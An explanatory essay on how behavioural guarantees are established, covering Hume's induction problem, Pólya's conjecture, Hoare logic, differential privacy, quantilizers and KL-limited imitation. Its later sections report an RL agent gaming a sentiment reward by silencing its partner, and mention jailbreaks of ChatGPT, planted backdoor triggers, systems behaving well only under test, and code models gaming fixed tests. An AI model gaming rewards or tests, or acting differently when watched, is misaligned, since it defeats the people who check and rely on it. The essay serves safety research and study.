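# Proof, experiment and guarantees about how systems behave

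## Claims settled by experiment and claims settled by proof

A guarantee about a system's behaviour is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every case in a specified range, or fails with at most a specified probability. "This lift never moves with its doors open" becomes a guarantee once somebody has defined "moves" and "open" and specified which loads and faults the claim covers. People support such claims either by running the system many times and observing what happens, or by describing it mathematically and deducing from the description that the property holds.

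Engineers developed most of their deductive methods for programs that people write line by line. A growing share of software now consists of systems trained on data, such as the language models behind chatbots, and it is less clear what anyone can guarantee about them. The distinction between proof and experiment and the vocabulary for it are much older than computers.

### Relations of ideas and matters of fact

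In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a 1748 book, the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided everything people can investigate into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Mathematics consists of relations of ideas. Hume's examples are Pythagoras's theorem and the statement that three times five equals half of thirty. People can discover these truths by thought alone, and they would remain true even if nature contained no triangles. His example of a matter of fact is that the sun will rise tomorrow.

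Whether a claim can be settled by proof or only by experiment depends on whether denying it leads to a contradiction. Denying that three times five is half of thirty does, but denying that the sun will rise tomorrow does not, however sure everybody is that it will. Hume concluded that no demonstration can establish a matter of fact, since a demonstration works by showing that the denial contradicts itself.

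Philosophers now more often use the terms *a priori* and *a posteriori*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* says that a person can know a claim a priori if the knowledge needs no experience beyond learning the language ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and a posteriori if it rests on experience ("it is raining outside now"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the difference with two similar claims. It is a priori that 2 + 2 = 4, but the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any liquid make four quarts is a posteriori. The second claim is also false, since two quarts of water and two of the solvent carbon tetrachloride do not make four. Finding this out takes a measurement, and the result does not contradict the arithmetic.

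### Why observations do not entail a universal claim

A guarantee that covers every case in a range is a universal claim, but a test result describes only one case. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, called any inference from singular statements, such as reports of observations, to universal ones "inductive". Hume had asked what could justify this kind of inference, such as concluding that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because similar-looking bread has done so in the past.

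Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Inference from observed to unobserved cases needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. An a priori argument cannot establish this premise, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. An argument from experience, including an appeal to the principle's good record so far, cannot establish it either, because every such argument already relies on it.

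Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Some think that an a priori argument could at least show the conclusion of an induction to be probable, and Hume himself thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Whoever is right, a finite list of favourable cases entails nothing about a case that is not on the list, and this weaker point is enough for guarantees. The book chapter *Induction and Confirmation* also notes that no finite number of observations conclusively establishes a generalisation with an infinite range, although a single counterexample proves it false.

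Experiment can settle a claim about every case only when there are few enough cases to test them all. If a circuit's output depends only on two on/off switches, testing the four possible settings settles how it behaves. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test.

### Pólya's conjecture

The difference between "very many cases" and "all cases" is easiest to see in mathematics, where nobody can blame an exception on a faulty instrument or a change in nature. Every whole number above 1 is either a prime or a product of primes. Counting repeats, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 has four. The whole numbers from 1 to n can therefore be sorted into those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. The conjecture named after the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya is that, for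 every n from 2 upwards, the even group is no larger than the odd group.

Let λ(k) be +1 if k has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let L(n) be the sum λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(n). The conjecture is that L(n) ≤ 0 for all n ≥ 2. The number 1 has no prime factors, which counts as even, so L(1) = 1. The values from L(2) to L(8) are 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2.

Pólya checked the claim up to about 1,500 in 1919. *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*, by Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff, traces the later checks, in which Gupta reached 20,000 in 1940, Haselgrove 250,000 and Lehmer 600,000. None of these checks found an exception. In *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, Tanaka (1980) computed L(n) for every n up to a billion and found that the smallest exception is 906,150,257, where the sum is +1. That is more than a thousand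 times as far as Lehmer had checked. The sum is negative for every n from 587 to 906,150,255, so even a check of the first 900 million cases would not have shown that the claim is false.

Mathematicians had stopped believing the conjecture well before anyone found a counterexample. Brent and van de Lune (2011), in *A Note on Pólya's Observation Concerning Liouville's Function*, recount that Ingham proved in 1942 that the conjecture would imply an implausible relation among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 without finding a specific counterexample. He combined a theorem of Ingham's with a numerical calculation on the first 649 zeros to show that L(n) is positive for infinitely many n. His calculation suggested a counterexample near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹. Lehman found a counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960.

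Hume would class each of these calculations as a relation of ideas, so they were not experiments in his sense. But they bore on the conjecture in the same way that an experiment bears on a universal claim, because each covered only finitely many of infinitely many cases.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but only cases that satisfy its hypotheses. In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) used this condition to distinguish pure from applied mathematics. Pure mathematics asserts that if one statement is true of some entity, then another is true of it as well. Applying the result to something real requires a further premise, that this particular entity satisfies the hypothesis. Russell therefore considered Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry equally true, since each draws out the consequences of its own axioms. Which axioms fit physical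 space is a question for empirical science.

By a theorem of geometry, the angles of a triangle on a flat plane add up to 180 degrees. A triangle drawn on a globe from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round, and back up to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only flat planes. But a navigator who used the theorem on a long voyage would go wrong, and rereading the proof would not help. Einstein made the general point in *Geometry and Experience*, writing of mathematical propositions that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality."

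Hume had already applied the point to machines. A builder can use geometry to work out the right dimensions for every part, but can learn the law of motion that connects a body's weight and speed with its force only from experience. A proof about a machine thus shows what follows if certain definitions and assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for the actual machine. Some philosophers go further and deny that a proof can be about a machine at all, though others disagree.

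### The general form of a guarantee

Most guarantees about behaviour have the form "for every input x in X, the output f(x) has property P". X is the range of inputs the claim covers. The precise statement of P is the *specification*. The function f is the *model*, the mathematical description that the proof is about, as opposed to the running system.

For a boiler controller, let X be all temperature readings from 0 to 120 degrees, and let f be the rule "if the reading is above 90, burner off; otherwise, burner on". Let P be the property that the burner is off whenever the reading is above 90. The proof that f satisfies P has two cases. If x is above 90, f gives "off", as P requires. If x is 90 or below, P imposes no condition. The proof covers every reading in X, including the infinitely many between 90 and 91, of which tests can try only finitely many.

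The house can still burn down after P is proved. A broken sensor wire may produce a reading of −999, which lies outside X, and the rule happens to switch the burner on for that reading. P may also be the wrong property, because it concerns the reading, while the owner cares about the water. If the sensor is in a cool corner of the tank, the water can boil while P remains true. P is also too weak, since a burner that never lights would satisfy it. The description f may not match the equipment, because a valve that has stuck open stays open when the controller sends "off". Finally, the reasoning may contain a mistake, which is unlikely in a two-line proof but becomes quite likely when the proof runs to two thousand lines.

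The proof relies on the *assumption* that the valve closes when it receives the signal. It does not establish this, so somebody has to check it by inspecting and testing valves.

When no one can guarantee that P holds in every case, it may still be possible to guarantee that if inputs follow the distribution D, then f(x) has property P with probability at least 1 − δ. D describes how often each input occurs, and δ is the tolerated rate of failure. In the case of Pólya's conjecture, all the exceptions below one billion that Tanaka found lie in a stretch of fewer than 338,000 numbers. The inequality L(n) ≤ 0 therefore holds with probability above 99.96 per cent for a whole number drawn uniformly at random between 2 and one billion. But if the draws come only from the numbers between 906,210,001 and 906,470,000, the inequality fails every time, because L(n) is positive throughout that interval.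 Such a difference between the cases used to test or train a system and the cases it receives in use is called a *distribution shift*, and a mistake about D can do as much harm as a mistake about X.

### Checking the reasoning by machine

A priori reasoning can go wrong. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person adds up figures mentally for a tax return, gets a different total from a calculator, and reasonably drops the first answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Hawthorne extends this to proofs. Even someone who has worked through a proof carefully can lose the right to rely on it, for instance when an expert reports that it is probably mistaken. Proofs about programs are especially prone to error because they are long, dull and full of special cases. People who practise *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically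 that a program or network meets a specification, therefore often use a machine to check their proofs.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. The assistant breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed list of inference rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Larger parts of the assistant may search for steps automatically, but bugs in those parts cannot let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

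Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and defines "even" as "equal to 2k for some whole number k". The sum of 2j and 2k is 2(j + k), and the kernel confirms that this follows from the laws of arithmetic. If the user mistypes the definition as "equal to 3k", the sum of 3j and 3k is 3(j + k), and the kernel accepts this proof too. It has verified a true theorem about multiples of three, but the theorem is still labelled as one about even numbers. The kernel checks only the steps of the proof, so a reader has to check that the definitions mean what they should.

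The *trusted base* of a verified system is everything that must be correct for what was proved to be true of the running system. It includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, and the description of the hardware. Confidence in the checker rests partly on experience, like confidence in the calculator.

Other tools, called *verifiers* here, need no proof from the user. They take a system and a specification and try to determine whether the system meets the specification. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and *complete* if it approves every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since rejecting everything is sound and approving everything is complete. A guarantee needs soundness. If the verifier is not complete, a rejection may be a false alarm, so it doesn't show that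 the system lacks the property. Because of undecidability, no verifier for programs in general can be sound and complete and also always finish.

### Written programs and learned systems

The proof about the boiler was short because we could read the rule it followed. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour is determined by numbers found through training on data, rather than by rules someone wrote. It is usually a network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers. Training starts with largely random numbers. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this over a great many examples. The designer chooses the layout of the network, the data, the measure of error and the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but the procedure produces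 the numbers, of which a language model may have many billions.

Once trained, a network is as definite a function as the boiler rule. Anyone who has the numbers can compute f(x) for any x, so it is possible to prove things about f. But no line in the network corresponds to "above 90, burner off", so a proof has to work through the arithmetic of the whole chain. Stating P is often the harder problem. People train networks to tell pedestrians from lamp posts because nobody knows how to write the rule down. For the same reason, the designer of such a network has no P to prove, since "the picture shows a pedestrian" has no known definition in terms of pixel values.

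## Two guarantees derived from definitions

Some informal ideas, unlike the idea of a pedestrian, have exact definitions. One is that a published statistic should reveal little about any single person whose data went into it. Another is that an agent should not stray too far from ordinary behaviour. Each definition yields a guarantee after a few lines of algebra. Showing that a real survey or agent fits the definition is a separate problem, and for agents that learn from people it is harder than deriving the guarantee.

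### Differential privacy

If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have some disease, anyone who already knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last patient's status by subtraction. Adding enough random noise to the number prevents this. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016, the journal version of a 2006 paper) defines precisely how much noise is enough.

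Call the procedure that turns a database into a published output a *mechanism*, and call two databases neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A mechanism M is *ε-differentially private* if, for all neighbouring databases x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from M's own random choices, so the definition assumes nothing about how the data arose. Choosing ε is a policy decision, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε = 0, the probability of each output would be the same for every database, so the outputs would be useless.

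A mechanism without randomness cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores the data. If it gives different outputs for two databases, and we turn one database into the other by changing one person at a time, the output must change at some step. The databases before and after that step are neighbours, but the output before the change has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second, which no finite ε allows.

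Social scientists had a mechanism that fits the definition, *randomised response*, long before the definition existed. Dwork and colleagues trace it to a 1965 paper by Warner. Suppose the question is "Have you ever evaded tax?" Each respondent tosses a coin where the interviewer can't see it. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

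A tax evader says "yes" if the first toss is tails (probability 1/2) or if both tosses are heads (1/4), for a total probability of 3/4. An honest taxpayer says "yes" only if both tosses are heads, which has probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3. For the answer "no" the two probabilities swap, and the ratio is again 3. When many people take part, everyone else's coins contribute the same factor to both sides of the inequality, so that factor cancels. Therefore e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

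The ratio also limits what an observer can learn from an answer. If an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a respondent has evaded tax, the odds are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, hearing "yes" multiplies those odds by 3 (3/4 divided by 1/4), giving 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 per cent. Hearing "no" divides the odds by 3 and lowers the probability to about 3.6 per cent. Observers with other starting beliefs will reach different probabilities, but an answer can't multiply anyone's odds by more than 3, whatever their computing power or outside information, because the inequality doesn't depend on the observer.

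The survey can still be used to estimate the share of the population that has evaded tax. If a fraction p of respondents have evaded tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, or 1/4 + p/2. If 35 per cent of 10,000 people say "yes", the estimate of p is 20 per cent, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

Other mechanisms can offer the same ε with less error. The hospital can do this by adding Laplace noise to its count before publishing it. This noise is a random number y with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|). One patient changes the count by one, and shifting the density by one changes it by a factor of at most e^ε at every point. The typical error is about 1/ε patients, however many patients there are, whereas the error in a count estimated from coin tosses grows with the square root of the number of respondents. But patients have to trust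 the hospital with their true data, while respondents who toss their own coins don't have to trust anyone with theirs.

### Later processing and repeated use

Somebody who gets hold of the published output may combine it with voter rolls, social media or records that do not exist yet. None of this weakens the guarantee. Let g be any function that someone applies to the output, and let S be any set of results. Write T for the set of outputs that g turns into a member of S. Then g(M(x)) is in S exactly when M(x) is in T, so

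Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ S].

If g is itself randomized, the inequality holds for every outcome of its own random choices, and therefore also on average. The proof requires g to use only the output, because someone who can also read the original database can easily break the guarantee.

Repeated use does weaken the guarantee, but by a known amount. Let M₁ and M₂ be mechanisms with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ that use separate random choices. For any pair of outputs a and b (taking the case where the outputs can be listed), the probability of getting both is

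Pr[M₁(x) = a] × Pr[M₂(x) = b] ≤ e^(ε₁+ε₂) × Pr[M₁(x′) = a] × Pr[M₂(x′) = b].

Summing this over all pairs in any set S gives the definition with ε₁ + ε₂ in place of ε. The argument still works if an analyst chooses M₂ after seeing a, as long as the chosen mechanism satisfies the definition with ε₂ for every value of a.

In the tax survey, asking the same person again with fresh coins can multiply the observer's odds by 3 a second time. Successive answers of "yes" raise the observer's estimate from 10 per cent to 25, then 50, 75 and 90. The person running a database can set a total in advance and refuse further questions once the ε's add up to it. Dwork and colleagues point out that the ε's also add up across releases that nobody coordinated. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish statistics with parameter ε, the publications together are 2ε-differentially private.

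### Checking the survey itself

The proof covers every observer and every database, but it assumes fair coins. If respondents used an app instead of a coin, and a bug made the first toss come up tails nine times in ten, tax evaders would say "yes" with probability 0.95 and honest taxpayers with probability 0.05. The ratio would be 19, and an observer's estimate of the chance that a respondent evades tax could rise from 10 per cent to 68 per cent. The proof would still be valid, and the answers would look normal to anyone who did not know the true rate of tax evasion. Finding the bug would require reading the code or tossing the app's coin many times.

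A program can also fail to provide the guarantee in subtler ways. An attacker who can predict the app's random numbers can remove the noise. Laplace noise is defined over the real numbers, but computers round, and Mironov observed that rounding can make an output possible for one database and impossible for its neighbour. Engineers who train networks with differential privacy face the same kind of problem, which is one reason people audit the training code.

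The guarantee may also differ from what a respondent hoped for, because differential privacy limits only the difference that the respondent's own data make. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, who an observer knows is a smoker. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, the observer concludes that Alice is at high risk, and would have concluded the same if she had stayed out of the study.

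When several people share a secret, their answers together can reveal it. By the same reasoning as for repeated use, the guarantee for a group of k people has the parameter kε, but the algebra does not show which respondents belong to such a group. If either everyone or nobody in a household of five has an infection, five "yes" answers in a randomised survey about it multiply the odds that they are infected by 3⁵ = 243, which raises a belief of 10 per cent to 96 per cent.

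### The quantilizer

The second derivation concerns an agent, here a program that chooses actions. Its designers write a *utility function* that scores outcomes, and a *maximiser* takes whichever action has the highest expected score. This goes badly if the function omits something that matters. An agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market has no reason to avoid crashing the market. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

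A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it samples from γ, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser.

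Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If a is among the best fraction q, then Q(a) = γ(a)/q, because the quantilizer scales up the probabilities it kept so that they add to 1. If a is outside that fraction, Q(a) = 0. If a is on the boundary, Q(a) is between these two values. In every case, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the utility function leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, except that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

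Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of sampling an action from the base distribution. This proves the theorem that, for every non-negative cost function, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution.

Suppose there are a million actions, all equally likely under γ, and one of them is a disaster with cost 1. The base cost is one in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 actions. If the disaster is one of them, it happens with probability one in 10,000, which equals the bound. Otherwise it doesn't happen. A maximiser is certain to cause the disaster if that action scores highest.

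The proof works for the same reason as the one for differential privacy. Both definitions require any outcome to be at most e^ε or 1/q times as probable under one distribution as under another. Because this limit applies to each outcome separately, the guarantees hold no matter which outcomes an attacker finds revealing or which actions turn out to be harmful.

No other agent with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility. If an agent took some action a* with probability above γ(a*)/q, a cost function that is 1 for a* and 0 for everything else would break the bound. Any agent that satisfies the bound for all cost functions must therefore take each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, and it maximizes expected utility by giving the best actions as much probability as this limit permits. An approximate version is easy to build by drawing 100 actions from γ and taking the best.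 This agent can only take a if a turned up in one of the draws, which has probability at most 100γ(a), so it also satisfies the bound for q = 0.01.

### Costs that the bound does not control

The theorem multiplies the base cost but does not determine its size. If people cause a disaster in one decision out of a hundred, the bound for q = 0.01 is a probability of 1, which excludes nothing. Only observations of how people behave and what their actions lead to can support a disaster rate like one in a million.

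The bound also covers only a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, an agent that presses digits at random on a vault's keypad has a one in a million chance of entering the correct six-digit code. If the agent chooses the whole sequence as a single action, with q = 0.1, the theorem limits the probability of opening the vault to one in 100,000. But if it applies q = 0.1 to each press separately, it always picks the digit its utility function ranks highest. If that is the next digit of the code each time, it opens the vault with certainty, even though no single press is unusual. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent across decisions, which is not true of the vault.

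The proof requires that harm is never negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. It therefore fails if some actions do hidden good, which counts as negative harm. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) examines what can still be guaranteed in that case. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do hidden harm worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden good worth 1,000. The base distribution does no harm on average, yet every action in the top 1 per cent could be harmful. The theorem holds again if only the harm is counted, but the average harm under the base distribution is then 500 and the bound is 50,000, when no action can do more than 1,000.

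When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, Carey finds a guarantee only for imitating the base distribution exactly. He thinks this case fits a fully general autonomous agent, since almost anything such an agent does may have large and distant consequences. For narrower tasks he leaves the matter to experiment. That seems right, because the theorem assumes that hidden benefits cancel hidden harms in ordinary behaviour, and whether they do is an empirical question.

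### When the base distribution is itself learned

Few people could write down how likely a human is to take each possible action, so the obvious substitute is a network trained to imitate humans. Developers of language models do something close to this. They first train a network to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it to earn more reward, while penalising it for diverging from the original predictor.

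The usual measure of how far an agent π has moved from a base β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)), measured in nats. It is the average, over the actions of π, of the logarithm of the probability ratio that a quantilizer limits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore has a divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Limiting the average is weaker than limiting every ratio. An agent limited to a divergence of 10 nats could take an action about three times out of four even if the base takes it only one time in a million. But if the base gives an action probability zero, no agent with a finite divergence can take it.

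Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this protection can fail when the base is an imitation of the people one trusts. Suppose the human would never wipe a certain disk, and the imitation gives that action a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is still an excellent copy by the measure that training reduces, KL(human‖imitation), which is about 0.001. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 on top of the imitation could wipe the disk one time in ten. The quantilizer's theorem still holds, but its bound depends on the imitation's expected cost rather than the human's.

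The main theorem in the paper explains why even a large amount of training data may not remove the error, at least for an idealised imitator. This imitator treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the human behaves, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. For any program that fits the human's behaviour so far, and some simple event E that has never happened, there is a second program that behaves like the first until E happens and then pursues reward. The second program is longer by Δ, the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward and the search for a good strategy. As long as E has not happened, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The imitator therefore keeps giving the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

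An agent that seeks reward can wait for E and then behave as the second program does. The switch adds roughly Δ bits of divergence in total, no matter how long the agent continues afterwards. If Δ were 30, that would be about 21 nats. This holds whether or not the human would ever behave like this. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is a formal version of Hume's point about unobserved cases, and it assigns an amount of divergence to each alternative that the data cannot exclude.

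The theorem establishes that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within the budget. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on the reward, and training might not find it. No one can run the idealised imitator, since it requires infinite computation. A different measure of distance wouldn't obviously help. Under a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, for example, an agent could take a disastrous action one time in a hundred even if the base were a perfect copy of a human who would never take it.

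Cohen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned reward when a program rated the sentiment of the student's reply as positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

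The agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and the program rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. The agent used most of its budget early to establish the silence, and continuing it used very little. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. When another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

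A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the imitation of them, but they judged this rather than measuring it in the training data. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that it left one step of the argument untested. In the theorem, the strategy is simple to describe because it pursues reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. So the evidence supports the claim that an agent can, within a small budget, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, but it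 doesn't establish that a capable agent would steer it into something catastrophic.

### Pessimistic imitation

As a repair, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help.

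If the true description μ of the human is in the plausible set, the pessimistic probability ν(a) is at most μ(a) for every action. Replacing μ(a) with a smaller value can only increase the KL divergence, so KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ). An agent that stays within its KL budget relative to the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the human. The quantilizer's bound also holds for the human, since an agent that keeps the probability of every action below ν(a)/q also keeps it below μ(a)/q. If the human never wipes the disk, μ(a) is zero for that action, so the agent never wipes it either.

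The guarantee now depends on μ being in the plausible set. That holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the designer starts with a class of hypotheses that includes μ and sets the threshold for plausibility low enough, given μ's initial weight. Nobody can check this by looking at μ, because anyone who had μ would not need an imitator. A cautious agent may also ask for help very often at first, although the probability of asking shrinks to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues know of no way to compute a good approximation. They suggest that several separately trained networks could stand in for the plausible set, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks might miss the same hypothesis.

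Pessimism about the reward is easier to try out. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusted a learned reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, so that it would not overrate them. With the ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty made results much worse. With the pessimistic one, the language model did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from its base. Distance from the base is therefore not harmful in itself. But this result comes from comparing trained models on particular cases, and unlike the inequality for the pessimistic imitator, it gives no bound for untested ones.

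## The view that only proof gives a guarantee

Some computer scientists conclude that only a proof can guarantee how a system behaves, because tests leave some cases unchecked. They developed this view for hand-written programs in the 1960s, and others have since extended it to AI.

### Hoare's rules for programs

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science, because in principle anyone can deduce everything a program will do from its text. He gave a small set of rules for doing so, adapted from earlier work by Robert Floyd.

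The rules concern statements that programmers now write as {P} C {Q} and call Hoare triples. C is a piece of code, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end.

The instruction x := f sets x to the value of the expression f. Q is true of x afterwards only if Q was true of f beforehand. For example, r ≥ 10 is true after r := r − 5 only if r − 5 ≥ 10 was true before it. If one piece of program leads from P to R and another from R to Q, running them in that order leads from P to Q.

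Loops are harder because the number of repetitions can vary with the input. Hoare's rule for loops uses a *loop invariant*, a statement I that each pass through the loop keeps true. Suppose the loop repeats C as long as a condition B holds. If {I and B} C {I} is true, and I is true before the loop starts, then I remains true after one pass, and therefore after any number of passes. When the loop stops, I is still true and B is false.

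Hoare's example divides x by y by subtracting y again and again until what is left is smaller than y:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

All the variables hold non-negative whole numbers. With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2. Hoare proved that for every x and y, if the program finishes, then x = r + y × q and r < y.

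The invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true when the loop begins, because r is then x and q is 0. If it is true at the start of a pass, it is still true at the end, because the pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, and (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q. The condition y ≤ r keeps r − y from being negative, which the variables can't hold. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y when it stops. This proves both parts of the claim for every pair of numbers. The argument uses mathematical induction, which despite its name is deduction and does not need Hume's premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

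The program still has a fault. If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop runs forever. The theorem remains true because it covers only runs that finish, and Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no way to prove that a program finishes. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* restates the example for Why3, a modern verification tool, and makes two additions to prove that the program finishes. It requires the divisor to be greater than 0, and it names a quantity, the remainder, that decreases on every pass and can't go below 0.

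Anyone who tries to prove that the program finishes finds this fault at once, because r − y is smaller than r only if y is greater than 0. A tester who ran a billion tests, drawing y at random from the 32-bit numbers each time, would still miss it about four times in five. A careful tester would think to try 0, but some faults are triggered by less obvious values.

Hoare also allowed for differences in computer arithmetic. Computers have a largest number they can store, and when a sum exceeds it, some machines stop, some return the largest number, and some start again from 0. He chose nine axioms that hold under all three conventions as long as no number is negative, so the division proof applies to each kind of machine. If a program relies on one convention, an attempt to prove it from these axioms fails and exposes the dependence before anyone moves the program to another computer. Hoare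 hoped that people would eventually prove the compiler and the hardware design correct too. Confidence in a program's results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

### Counting the untested cases

According to Hoare, programmers instead tried a program on particular cases, changed it when the results were wrong, and believed that it would always work once it worked on a reasonable variety of examples. His Dutch colleague Edsger Dijkstra objected to this practice, saying that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, a dictum programmers still repeat.

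The dictum has exceptions when the cases are few, as with two on/off switches, but the number of cases grows very fast. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A million computers working in parallel could finish in about five hours, but adding a third 32-bit number would increase that to 2.5 million years. Most programs also keep data in memory between inputs, which multiplies the number of cases by the number of possible memory states.

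A tester can reply that most of these cases are alike, so testing a few of each kind is enough. But the tester has to reason from the text of the program to know that two cases are alike, and that reasoning is already part of a proof.

### Attackers look for the untested case

A failure that almost never happens by accident can still be easy to cause on purpose. Suppose a bug in a login routine admits anyone who types one particular 64-bit value. A tester trying a billion random values a second would need centuries to find it, and the failure rate for ordinary users is practically zero. An attacker who reads the code might find the value in an afternoon and could then get in every time. The low failure rate applies only to the distribution of inputs that ordinary users type, which is different from the attacker's.

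*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to AI. It points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. Someone who controls a network's training could also plant a hidden trigger that testers would have no practical way of finding. The system itself may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. These cases show that testing can miss a lot, but not that a proof would have caught what it missed. For ChatGPT, a proof would have needed a precise definition of the answers it should not give, and nobody had one.

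An AI system that writes programs can exploit tests in a simpler way. If training rewards it for passing a fixed set of tests, it may learn to write code that gives the right answers only on those tests. David Dalrymple, the first author of that paper, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that such a system would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker, which accepts only code proved correct in all cases. (ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.) The system could still exploit a weak specification, like the one a boiler controller meets by never lighting the burner.

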